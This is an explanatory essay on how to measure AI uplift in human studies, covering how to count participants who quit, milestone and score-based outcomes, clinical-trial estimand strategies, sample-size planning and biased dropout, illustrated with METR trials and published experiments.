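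Researchers can instead record how far each person got. Even people who achieve nothing then have a result, so researchers can compare everyone they assigned. Tasks with no natural end almost require this approach. A programmer who has halved a program's running time can always try to cut it further, so a researcher who wants completion times has to pick an arbitrary speed at which the job counts as done.

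### Milestones and the furthest step

The least ambitious change is to record only whether each person succeeded within a fixed period. This avoids having to time people who never finish, but it gives up all information about speed and has little statistical power when success is rare. If 5% of people finish the hard task without AI and 10% finish with it, a study would need more than 400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most uplift studies are far smaller.

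Researchers can learn more from a small study by recording milestones, which are intermediate steps a participant must complete to finish the task. Suppose the task in the twenty-person example has four steps, the last of which completes it. The table gives invented figures for the furthest step each person completed within eight hours.

| Furthest step completed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
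| Step 1 | 2 people | 1 person |
| Step 2 | 2 people | 1 person |
| Step 3 | 2 people | 1 person |
| Step 4 (finished) | 4 people | 7 people |

Averaging the step numbers gives 2.8 without AI and 3.4 with it, but this treats each step as equally valuable, and the last one may be harder than the other three together. An ordinal model uses only the order of the steps. For each step, it compares the two groups' odds of getting at least that far, meaning the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't. With AI, the odds are 2.25 times as high for step 2, 2.67 times for step 3 and 3.5 times for step 4. The usual version assumes that the true ratio is the same at every step, and here it estimates that ratio at about 3.1. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 0.5 to 18.

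How much an ordinal model gains over a plain count of finishers depends on how participants are spread over the steps. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all participants who stop at each step, then for two arms of equal size the information in the comparison is roughly proportional to

1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + …)

On the hard task, 7.5% of people across the two arms finish. The expression equals 0.21 if the analyst records only whether each person finished. It equals 0.91, more than four times as much, if the analyst also records the step at which the others stopped (about a third of all participants at step 1, a third at step 2 and a quarter at step 3). Recording the steps would reduce the required sample from more than 400 people per arm to a little over 90. In the twenty-person example, where more than half of the participants finished, the gain is only about 11%.

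That saving depends on AI helping about equally at every step, which it may well not do. Suppose a task consists of writing a plan and then building something from it, with 100 people in each arm. Without AI, 60 people complete the plan and 30 of them complete the build. With AI, 90 complete the plan but only 20 complete the build. If one person is chosen at random from each arm, the person with AI gets further 42% of the time, the person without it gets further 27% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. An ordinal analysis would therefore favor AI, even though a third fewer people finished the task with it.

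The share who finish is the share who reach a milestone multiplied by the share of those people who go on to finish:

- Without AI: 60% × 50% = 30%
- With AI: 90% × 22% = 20%

Reporting both factors reveals the problem but not its cause. The extra 30 planners may be less skilled, or the AI may write plausible plans that nobody can carry out.

When researchers add up milestones, the result also depends on where they place them. With one point for the plan and one for the build, the averages in this example are 1.1 with AI and 0.9 without it. If the researchers divide the build into four parts worth a point each, and only the people who complete the build pass any of them, the averages become 1.7 with AI and 1.8 without it. This change doesn't affect the ordinal model, since nobody stops between the new milestones, but marking five stages of planning and ignoring the build would. Researchers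 should therefore fix the milestones before they see any results, preferably with advice from someone who has done the task and knows where people get stuck.

Even a milestone very close to completion can be a poor substitute for it. METR's Spanish-language list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, includes a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes written by AI agents that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A study that counted passing the tests as almost finishing would have overrated about half of these changes, and the error could differ between people working with AI and people working alone.

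### Scores at regular intervals

Researchers can periodically score the quality of each person's work instead of marking steps. This produces a curve for each participant, and comparing the average curves of the two arms shows when AI helps and how much. The measures in earlier sections are the special case where the score is 0 until someone finishes and 1 from then on. The average score at any moment is then the cumulative incidence of finishing, and the area under the average curve is the average amount of time for which the task was already finished.

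Partial credit changes that comparison, sometimes a lot. If everyone still working at eight hours in the twenty-person example gets half marks and the people who quit get none, the average score is 60% without AI and 80% with it. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20 because more people without AI were still working and so earned partial credit. The smaller gap is misleading if their unfinished work is worthless.

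The analyst still needs a rule for people who quit. One option is to keep using a person's last score until the time limit, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure what that person would produce in a day when free to give up. But for someone who lost their internet connection, this wrongly assumes that they would have made no further progress. These are the same choices as before, but they often matter less, because a person who left with 80% of the marks could have gained at most another 20%.

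*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored novices as they worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the most involved ones. Participants gave their "best guess" answer, their confidence and notes at regular intervals. The control group could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well out of date.

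The study combined two designs. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work either with AI or without it. Alternating lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, but what someone learns from a chatbot on one question may help them answer the next question without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

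AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The AI group's scores improved over time on most of the sets of tasks, while the control group's hardly changed. The benefit of AI therefore grew as people kept working, and a study with a shorter time limit would probably have found a smaller benefit. Completion times could not easily have shown this pattern, because the great majority of answers in both groups were still wrong at the end. The control group's scores may have stayed flat because the novices had reached the limit of what they could learn from the internet, or because they had stopped trying. Most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, so they had a reason to stay but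 little reason to improve their answers.

On one set of tasks, the AI group's scores fell slightly over time. The average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, which Zhang and colleagues regard as statistically similar. They suspect that AI helped little because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. An analyst who recorded each person's best score so far would have missed the decline, because that number can never fall. The best score so far is a fair measure when participants can see how well they are doing, for example by timing a program, but someone answering a hard question usually can't tell which of several guesses was the best.

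Participants in this study were poor judges of whether they had succeeded. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it about 35%. If the researchers had let participants stop when they believed they were done and recorded that as the completion time, most of the recorded times would have been for wrong answers.

For questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit based on edit distance, the number of options a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. The AI group was closer to the right answer at every checkpoint. This supports the main result, but edit distance can reward caution over knowledge. If two of ten options are correct, a person who selects nothing is two changes away, while a person who selects both correct options and three wrong ones is three changes away,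 even though the second person arguably knows more.

### Time to equal performance

A difference in scores is hard to interpret when nobody knows what a point is worth. Researchers can convert it back into hours by asking how long each group takes to reach the same score. In a note on ways of measuring AI ability, METR (2026) describes each person or AI agent by a function s(x), the score reached after spending x in time, money or computing. The inverse function gives the amount needed to reach a chosen score. The speed-up at that score is then

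speed-up = time needed without AI / time needed with AI

METR's pilot study of November 30, 2026, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, used this approach to compare two Anthropic AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an AI model extra training. The Fable 5 group reached the eight-hour performance of the Opus 4.6 group after roughly 4.4 hours, which gives the reported speed-up of 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4).

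This design avoids the main problem with METR's earlier experiment, that programmers refused to take part or held back tasks rather than work without AI, because everyone in the pilot had an AI model and there was only one task. In the earlier experiment, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who volunteered, and recorded hours had become unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments as one remedy, possibly with higher pay.

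The drawback is that the pilot does not measure uplift compared with having no AI. Multiplying the 1.8 ratio by an earlier estimate of how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI would give that uplift only if both ratios apply to the same score on the same kind of task. The 1.8 ratio also covers only active human time, so a model that works unattended for longer between instructions could save the person hours of attention without delivering the result any sooner. METR labels the study a research note, a format that gets less review than its full reports, and the study covers only one task, so it can't show whether the ratio would be similar on others.

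The twenty-person example shows how this kind of speed-up depends on the score at which the researcher measures it. In this example, the score is the share of the group that has finished.

| Share finished | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 50% | not reached | 6 | unknown |

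The group without AI reached a score of 40% after five hours and made no further progress in the eight-hour day. The group with AI reached 40% after four hours, so the speed-up at that score is 1.25. Dividing the full eight hours by four would inflate the speed-up to 2 by counting the three hours without progress. Comparing groups at the slower one's final score is reliable only if that group was still improving at the end, which researchers can check by plotting scores over time. In the novice trial, the same calculation could have produced almost any speed-up because the control group's scores were nearly flat.

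A less extreme slowdown in progress has a similar effect. Suppose that one model's users score 5% higher than another's at every moment. If scores rise in proportion to time, the first group reaches the second group's eight-hour score after 7.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.05. If scores rise quickly and then level off, following the curve 1 − e^(−t/2), the first group reaches that score after about 5.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.46. The larger figure is defensible, since late improvements do take longer, but it is sensitive to small errors in the scores. When a curve is almost flat, a slight change in its height shifts the time at which it reaches a given score by hours.

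The way the analyst averages the runs can also change which group appears to be ahead. Suppose three people with an older model have made a program 2, 2 and 8 times as fast by the end of the day, and three people with a newer model have made it 3, 3 and 4 times as fast by hour four. The older model's group has the higher mean speed-up, 4 against 3.3, so by that measure the newer group has not caught up yet. The newer group is already ahead if the analyst compares medians, 3 against 2, or averages the program's running times instead of the speed-up factors. The median has the advantage that it ranks the groups the same way whether the analyst uses speed-up factors or running times.

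### Runs that never reach the threshold

A comparison of average curves uses every run, including those that never reach the chosen score, whose low scores pull the average down. But the point where the group's average crosses that score may not describe anyone in the group. If four people out of five have not sped up their program at all and the fifth has made theirs 11 times as fast, the average speedup is 3, so the group reaches a threshold of 3 that only one member passed.

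The other approach is to record when each person passes the threshold, but some people never pass it, and the analyst must again choose how to count them. If the threshold is the median score of the slower group at eight hours, up to half of that group will never have exceeded it. Lowering the threshold reduces their number but also shifts the comparison towards the easy part of the task.

Taking the best of several attempts also hides failures. In an older benchmark, METR collected 71 attempts by 61 experts at seven AI research tasks and scored AI agents by their best result across several runs. This is sensible for a computer program, because someone can run it ten times overnight and keep the best result. In a study of people, the same method would ignore most participants, much as timing only the finishers does.

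Prime Intellect, an AI company, has published a ranking of AI agents that try to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed level of error. The agents start from 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. GPT-5.5 got down to 3,234, which closes 8.1% of that gap, and Kimi K2.7 got down to 3,240, or 7.2%. The table lists "no record" for GLM 5.3, so the average depends on how the analyst treats that result. The three agents closed 5.1% of the gap on average if GLM 5.3 counts as zero progress, and the average is 7.7% if it is excluded.

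## Which question is the number meant to answer?

The views described so far disagree partly because they concern different quantities. From the same twenty records, an analyst can correctly calculate the average among finishers, a Kaplan-Meier curve and the share of participants who finished, and each answers a different question. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, and drug regulators now expect them to choose which question a trial will answer before it starts.

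The rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on common standards. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), requires researchers to define their estimand in advance, including how it treats each "intercurrent event", an event after treatment begins that changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. In an uplift study, quitting the task is an intercurrent event, whereas ICH would treat task times that went unrecorded because of a lost internet connection as missing data.

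Records often don't distinguish between the two. ICH gives the example of a patient entered as "loss to follow-up" who actually stopped treatment because it wasn't working. Likewise, a participant marked "dropped out" may have given up because she was stuck.

### Five ways to handle quitting

E9(R1) lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to quitting, they match the views already described fairly well.

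| Strategy | Question about AI | Matching method |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people assigned to AI do, whether or not they quit along the way? | Recording everyone until the time limit |
| Composite variable | How do they do if quitting counts as a bad result? | RMST with quitters unfinished until the limit, penalised averages, win ratio |
| While on treatment | What do they achieve before they quit? | Cumulative incidence, last score before quitting |
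| Hypothetical | What would they achieve if nobody quit? | Kaplan-Meier with quitters censored |
| Principal stratum | What does AI do for people who would finish either way? | Lee bounds for always-finishers |

In the twenty-person example, the first three strategies in the table all give completion rates of 40% without AI and 70% with it, because nobody who quit came back. If a quitter had returned and finished, only the treatment policy strategy would count that as a success.

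The composite strategy can go wrong if an analyst takes it straight from medical software. *tteICE* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that applies all five strategies to completion times. Its composite outcome is the time to whichever event comes first. That makes sense when both events are bad, such as a tumour growing and a patient dying, but in an uplift study finishing is good and quitting is bad. Here the program would report that 60% of people without AI and 80% with AI had "finished or quit", which mixes success with failure. The study should instead give quitters a poor result, much as ICH suggests giving patients who die a score that reflects having no ability to function.

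Statisticians also disagree about the names. Deng and colleagues classify cumulative incidence as "while on treatment". *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Fang and Jin, 2025) makes it a sixth strategy, because E9(R1) gives little guidance on time-to-event outcomes. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) interprets "while alive", the version of "while on treatment" used for deaths, as the effect if nobody could die. In an uplift paper, "while on treatment" alone could therefore mean either 40% and 70% or the 46% and 76% that come from censoring quitters. It is safer to state how the analysis treats quitters.

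To use the hypothetical strategy, researchers must describe the situation they are imagining. ICH says that an effect "if everyone had continued" is not well defined until researchers explain why people would have continued. Participants who stay because the pay is better may work harder than those who stay because a supervisor is watching. Deng and colleagues offer two versions, one in which nobody quits and one in which treated participants quit at the same rate as untreated participants. The second version gives 40% and 64% in the twenty-person example.

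Hernán and colleagues object to hypothetical effects that nobody could bring about, such as the effect of a heart drug if other deaths were impossible. The objection is weaker for uplift studies, because researchers can pay participants enough that few quit. Hernán and colleagues also note that in drug trials, people often confuse the effect if everyone had followed the plan with the effect among those who did. The same confusion could arise here. Among participants who didn't quit, four of eight (50%) finished without AI and seven of nine (78%) finished with it, but these groups are selected, so the rates don't estimate what would happen if nobody quit.

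The usual average over finishers matches none of the five strategies. It resembles a principal stratum estimate, but ICH says that comparing the people who happen to avoid an event in each arm is "very difficult to justify". Hernán and colleagues think even a correct principal stratum effect has no direct relevance to decision makers, because they can't tell which people it applies to. ICH mentions a partial solution, finding suitable people in a trial period before random assignment. An uplift study could admit only people who had already finished a similar task without AI. An employer could recognise such people, though some of them would still fail the real task.

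### What three users need to know

Hernán and colleagues' main complaint about E9(R1) is that researchers start from a list of awkward events instead of the decision they want to inform. Starting from the decision makes it much easier to choose between the methods.

A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool pays for every hour its staff work, including hours on jobs that nobody finishes, so it needs the total hours worked per finished job. In the twenty-person example, this was 13.25 without AI and 7.21 with it. Because these figures only record costs, they require no assumption about the hazard or about what quitters would have done. If a finished job is worth ten hours' wages to the firm, the tool is worth up to 3.25 hours' wages per assignment: 0.25 for the hours saved and 3 for the extra chance of finishing. A firm that also loses money while a job is outstanding should look at the whole-group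 RMST.

Someone assessing misuse needs to know how likely a person is to finish within a plausible period. It matters little whether a novice makes a virus in week three or week seven if nobody would have stopped them in between. Small chances also add up when several people try. If 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds rises from 40% to 65%.

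Deciding how to count quitters is harder in this case because a determined attacker could get stuck but would not give up out of boredom. ICH lets researchers use different strategies depending on why people quit, provided they record the reasons. An analyst could count those who were stuck as failures and censor those who were bored. If the person who quit at 2.5 hours was bored and the other two quitters were stuck, the estimates would be 44% without AI and 70% with it, assuming independent censoring for the bored person.

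A forecaster of AI research speed needs to know how long researchers without AI would take to produce work of the same value. The time saved on individual tasks can be a poor guide to this. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked, among other things, how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median speed-up on tasks was 3 times. METR attributes this gap to people using AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. All these figures are self-reported, and programmers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

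The amount of work produced is also ambiguous. In an analysis of Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) found that an eightfold rise in code output could mean either that coding became at least 23 times as fast while additional code was worth little, or that coding sped up much less while additional code was worth a lot. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the changes made by 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. It treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

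In the twenty-person example, the forecaster can measure time to equal output in two ways. If each group attempts the task once, the speed-up is 1.25, measured at the point where 40% had finished. If people start another similar task whenever they finish, quit or reach the limit, output depends on hours per finished task, and the speed-up is 1.84. Research over several months is more like the second case, but research tasks are seldom interchangeable, and the ones people abandon may matter most.

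### The same twenty people in one table

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Comparison | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers' average time | 3.5 h | 4.29 h | 22% slower with AI | None of the three uses |
| Median time | Over 8 h | 6 h | Faster with AI, by an unknown amount | Planning when half of a group will be done |
| RMST, quitters censored | 5.98 h | 5.32 h | 0.66 h less with AI | Judging the help AI gives to people who keep trying |
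| RMST, whole group | 6.2 h | 5.4 h | 0.8 h less with AI | A firm that loses money while a job is unfinished |
| Constant-hazard mean, or hours worked per finished job | 13.25 h | 7.21 h | 1.84 times as fast with AI | A firm's labour costs, or research output over many similar tasks |
| Share finished in 8 hours | 40% | 70% | 30 points more with AI | Misuse assessment |
| Share finished if nobody quit | 46% | 76% | 30 points more with AI | Misuse by people who would not give up |
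| Time until 40% had finished | 5 h | 4 h | 1.25 times as fast with AI | Research output from a single set of tasks |

AI looks harmful only in the first row. The other rows agree on the direction but differ widely on the size.

### The demand for one speed-up figure

Many readers would find eight rows useless because they need a single number to put into a model of AI progress or a headline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a self-assessed productivity uplift of about four times among Anthropic's researchers as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but adds that the figure is probably too high. There is also a scientific argument for a standard measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that policymakers can't combine the findings of studies that use different outcomes.

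*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position. It recommends rich description over statistical power, arguing that uplift studies do not currently feed into a yes-or-no decision. Description can show how AI helps, but it cannot show whether a difference between two small groups is due to chance, and firms and governments do eventually have to make decisions.

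Researchers can give one headline figure if they choose it in advance for a stated use and put the completion rates next to it. They can fit "Within eight hours, 70% finished with AI and 40% without, and each finished job took 7.2 hours of work instead of 13.3" in an abstract. The shorter "AI made people 1.84 times as fast" is misleading. Readers with a different use can often calculate their own figure if the paper also gives the time limit and, for each arm, the number of people assigned, the number who finished, the finishers' average time and the total hours worked. These are enough to reproduce four of the eight rows.

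### What to fix before seeing the data

Researchers who choose among these quantities after seeing the results can pick the most flattering one. ICH therefore wants researchers to write down the estimand, the main method of analysis and the sensitivity analyses beforehand. For an uplift study, that means deciding at least five things.

The plan should say whether timing starts when participants receive the task or after they have learned to use the tool. It should also say whether the time an AI agent spends working alone counts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now use AI agents on several tasks at once. If someone spends one hour instructing an agent that then works alone for three, the task took one hour of the person's attention but four hours from start to finish.

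The time limit should match the intended use. For example, it could be a working day for an office tool or several months for a misuse assessment.

Researchers sometimes have to change the standard of success. Hong and colleagues cut one threshold in their laboratory trial to a fifth of its original level after the study ended, because they had supplied participants with too little DNA to reach it reliably. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen it to favor either arm.

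The plan should define how long a participant must be absent to count as having quit, and specify which strategy applies to each reason for quitting. Hong and colleagues, who followed E9(R1), chose a treatment policy strategy for success rates and a hypothetical strategy for times. ICH also asks for the number and timing of intercurrent events, such as quitting, in each arm, which would let readers see whether AI users quit less often or only later.

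In ICH's terms, a sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand and changes an assumption. Switching from counting quitters as failures to censoring them is not a sensitivity analysis, because it changes the question. A tipping-point analysis is more informative because it finds how far an assumption must shift before the conclusion changes. Suppose each arm has 100 people and the aim is to estimate how many would finish if nobody quit. Without AI, 25 finish and 20 quit, while with AI, 30 finish and 10 quit. If none of the AI quitters would have finished, AI's advantage disappears once five of the 20 people who quit without AI would have finished. Readers can then judge whether it is plausible that one in four of them would have.

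The plan also affects how hard researchers should try to keep people in the study. ICH encourages researchers to prevent missing data but warns that a trial becomes less realistic if it prevents events that would occur in ordinary practice. An uplift study of an office tool should therefore pay people to answer a final questionnaire even if they quit, but unusually high pay for continuing would change the behaviour the firm wants to learn about.

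### Why completions matter more than enrolment

A study in which few people finish is imprecise even if it enrols many. Fayers and Machin (1995), in *Sample size*, explain that the information in a survival trial comes from its events, which in their field are usually deaths. If all the patients have enrolled and nobody has died, the researchers know nothing about relative survival. In one stomach cancer trial, the planners needed 270 deaths, so they recruited 400 patients.

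The events in an uplift study are completions. In the twenty-person example, the confidence interval for the 1.84 speed-up was very wide because there were only eleven completions. The constant-hazard model would give an equally wide interval if a thousand people had taken part and the same numbers had finished, four without AI and seven with it.

Researchers can estimate the number of completions they need with Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses to plan a heart failure trial. For two arms of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio HR at the usual 5% significance level requires

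completions = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

If AI doubles the rate of finishing, this gives 66 completions across both arms. Dividing by the share of participants expected to finish gives the number to enrol:

| Share who finish, both arms together | People needed |
|---|---|
| 55% (as in the twenty-person example) | 120 |
| 20% | 330 |
| 7.5% | 880 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. That raises the number of completions needed from 66 to 111, which means recruiting 1,480 people if 7.5% finish.

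The expected share should be the share of participants who will actually finish. A planner who used the censored figures of 46% and 76% would expect 61% to finish and enrol about 108 people instead of 120. The choice of question can also affect how many participants the study needs. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* (Tai, Wee and Machin, 2011) found that a Fine-Gray analysis needs many more participants than a cause-specific one to detect a hazard ratio of the same size.

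Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows that a reasonable plan can still leave a trial with low power. They expected 18.8% of participants to complete the main sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, so they needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. They enrolled that many, but at the completion rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Fayers and Machin advise against relying on power calculations made after the results are in, and prefer confidence intervals, which directly show the effects that remain plausible.

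When deaths come more slowly than expected, Fayers and Machin recommend recruiting more patients or waiting longer before the analysis. An uplift study can likewise recruit more people or extend its time limit, provided the researchers base the decision only on the total number of completions, not on the difference between arms. Extending the limit is often cheaper, but it changes the estimand from the effect within eight hours to the effect within, say, sixteen. It also adds completions only if people still working at eight hours go on to finish.

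## Does stopping early show how long the task would have taken?

For participants who quit, researchers know only when they stopped, and a longer time limit would not show how long they would have taken to finish. Treating these participants as censored assumes that they would have been as likely to finish later as similar participants who kept working. This assumption, called independent censoring, fails if slow or discouraged people are more likely to quit, or if AI changes who quits.

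Stops that the researcher imposes are usually harmless, even when their timing depends on the results. Suppose a study ends for everyone when the 66th participant finishes. The cut-off depends on how fast people work, but *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that this "event-driven" censoring still meets the independence assumption. The cut-off stops everyone still working, regardless of how much longer they would have needed. But participants who quit choose when to stop, so researchers need evidence beyond the recorded times to learn what would have happened if those participants had continued.

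### Unequal losses between the arms

It is a warning sign when more people leave one arm than the other. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for students preparing for British school science exams, 33.2% of the control group missed the final test, against 27.7% of those with the tutor. The gap was wider in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment that gave some participants a protocol for working with AI in pairs. In the last exercise of the full-day event, 55% of the treatment group and 37% of the controls produced no document. Some had left early, while others stayed but submitted nothing. In an earlier exercise, pairs using the protocol were more than eight times as likely to produce nothing, probably because coordinating took too much of their time. The researchers used Lee bounds to allow for these losses.

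People in an uplift study know whether they have AI, so the closest medical parallel is a drug trial in which patients know what they are taking. One such trial compared sotorasib, a new lung cancer drug, with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. According to *Learning from sotorasib*, 13% of the docetaxel group dropped out early, against 1% of the sotorasib group. *Sotorasib in KRASG12C mutated lung cancer* estimates that the trial's analysis censored 33% of docetaxel patients and 16% of sotorasib patients in the first six months. The median time before the cancer progressed was 5.6 months with sotorasib and 4.5 with docetaxel, and the paper argues that informative censoring could explain at least part of this difference. That could happen if the healthier docetaxel patients left to seek something better, because the analysis would then estimate their outcomes from the sicker patients who stayed.

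The direction of the bias depends on who leaves. If the most capable people in a no-AI arm leave because they resent working without AI, the arm will look too slow and AI too helpful. If the people who are stuck leave, the arm will look too fast. The treatment group can also lose more people than the control group. In a melanoma trial, *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma* estimates that early censoring was more common with the experimental treatment (17.5% against 11.9%) and suggests side effects as a reason. People could similarly leave an AI arm because the tool frustrates them.

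### Losing AI and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI changes how readily people give up afterwards. In their first experiment, 354 people in the United States worked on 15 fraction problems online. The researchers randomly chose 191 of them to have an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the twelfth problem, the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone worked on the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

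The second experiment, with 667 people, was similar but began with three easy problems that everyone did without AI. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked solutions, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions, five with AI or a list of tips and then three with neither. The results for the final three problems were:

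| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Skipped (AI, control) | Solved (AI, control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185, 120 | 20%, 11% | 57%, 74% |
| Fractions, with easy problems first | 308, 277 | 10%, 7% | 71%, 77% |
| Reading | 85, 83 | 8%, 1% | 76%, 89% |

The skip rates of 20% and 11% in the first experiment are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. These rules removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users, because people who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The researchers would have had to remove another 24% of the AI users to match the control group's exclusion rate. If those had been the people who skipped most, the remaining AI users would have skipped almost no problems.

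Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed the second experiment to avoid it by basing exclusions on the easy problems at the start. Exclusion rates were then similar, and so were skip rates. Former AI users skipped about three percentage points more, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from roughly two points less to six points more. The difference in the reading experiment was significant, but the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, so that figure includes careless guesses. The evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing AI is more consistent than the evidence that they give up more often.

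Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, separate from ability. In the fraction experiments, however, wrong answers rose along with skips among former AI users. In the second fraction experiment, skips made up about a third of the unsolved problems for both former AI users and controls, so former AI users may have skipped more because they found the problems harder. In the reading experiment, skips made up about a third of the unsolved problems among former AI users and a tenth among controls, which looks more like a loss of persistence.

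Either explanation undermines censoring people who give up. If an analyst of the reading experiment assumed that people would have solved the problems they skipped as often as the ones they attempted, the solve rates would become about 83% and 90%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 13 points to 7.

How people use AI may matter too. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who get less practice do not learn what they can do alone.

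### Crossover studies and habitual users

In a crossover study, each participant works both with AI and without it. Those who start with AI do their unaided work just after losing it, as the people in these experiments did. Suppose 70% finish a task with AI and 40% finish without it, but only 30% finish without it if they have just been using it. If half the participants start with AI, the average without AI is 35%, and the measured uplift is 35 percentage points instead of 30. People can also learn things from AI that help them in the later unaided session, which would make the measured uplift smaller. Comparing only the first sessions avoids both problems but discards half the data. A long break between sessions might also work, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so these experiments don't show how long it would need to be.

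Studies in which each person works under only one condition have a similar problem if the no-AI arm consists of people who use AI every day. They then measure how losing AI affects habitual users. That is useful to a firm planning for an outage, but it doesn't show how much faster people work than they did before they had AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) warns that programmers' unaided skills may weaken as they use AI more, so an apparent speed-up could come from slower work without it.

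The persistence experiments are only indirect evidence about habitual users, because they tested the effect of a 10-to-15-minute session. Some control participants probably used chatbots in their daily lives. Participants could also skip a problem without penalty, whereas quitting a paid job usually has consequences.

Some habitual users may secretly use AI instead of quitting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this kind of contamination among the main threats to a valid comparison. Becker and colleagues found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of work meant to be done without it. A participant who cheats is recorded as a finisher, so hidden AI use can lower the quitting rate in a no-AI arm.

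### Abandoned tasks in METR's 2025 trial

In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. Using these 246 finished tasks, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, after adjusting for how long each programmer had expected the task to take without it.

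The analysis left out the unfinished tasks. Programmers failed to complete seven tasks in the "AI disallowed" group and six in the "AI allowed" group, although they had promised to do them all. They deliberately dropped another 24, including eleven that proved too hard, five that no longer mattered to the project, and three that somebody else had done. Whether a colleague happens to finish a task first has little to do with how long it would have taken, so censoring such tasks is reasonable, but those that proved too hard would probably have taken much longer than average.

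The programmers said that the ban on AI had not influenced which tasks they dropped, and the researchers' own review agreed. A rough calculation shows how much it would matter if they were wrong. Suppose all eleven tasks that proved too hard were in the "AI disallowed" group, so that leaving them out made unaided work look faster than it was. The analysis averages the logarithms of the times, so the slowdown would disappear if each of the eleven had taken k times as long as a finished task with the same forecast, where

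11 × ln(k) / (110 + 11) = ln(1.19)

This makes k nearly 7. If the seven unfinished tasks in that group had also been unusually long, about 3.5 times as long would be enough. Hard programming tasks can easily overrun by that much, but it is unlikely that nearly all the tasks that did so were in one group.

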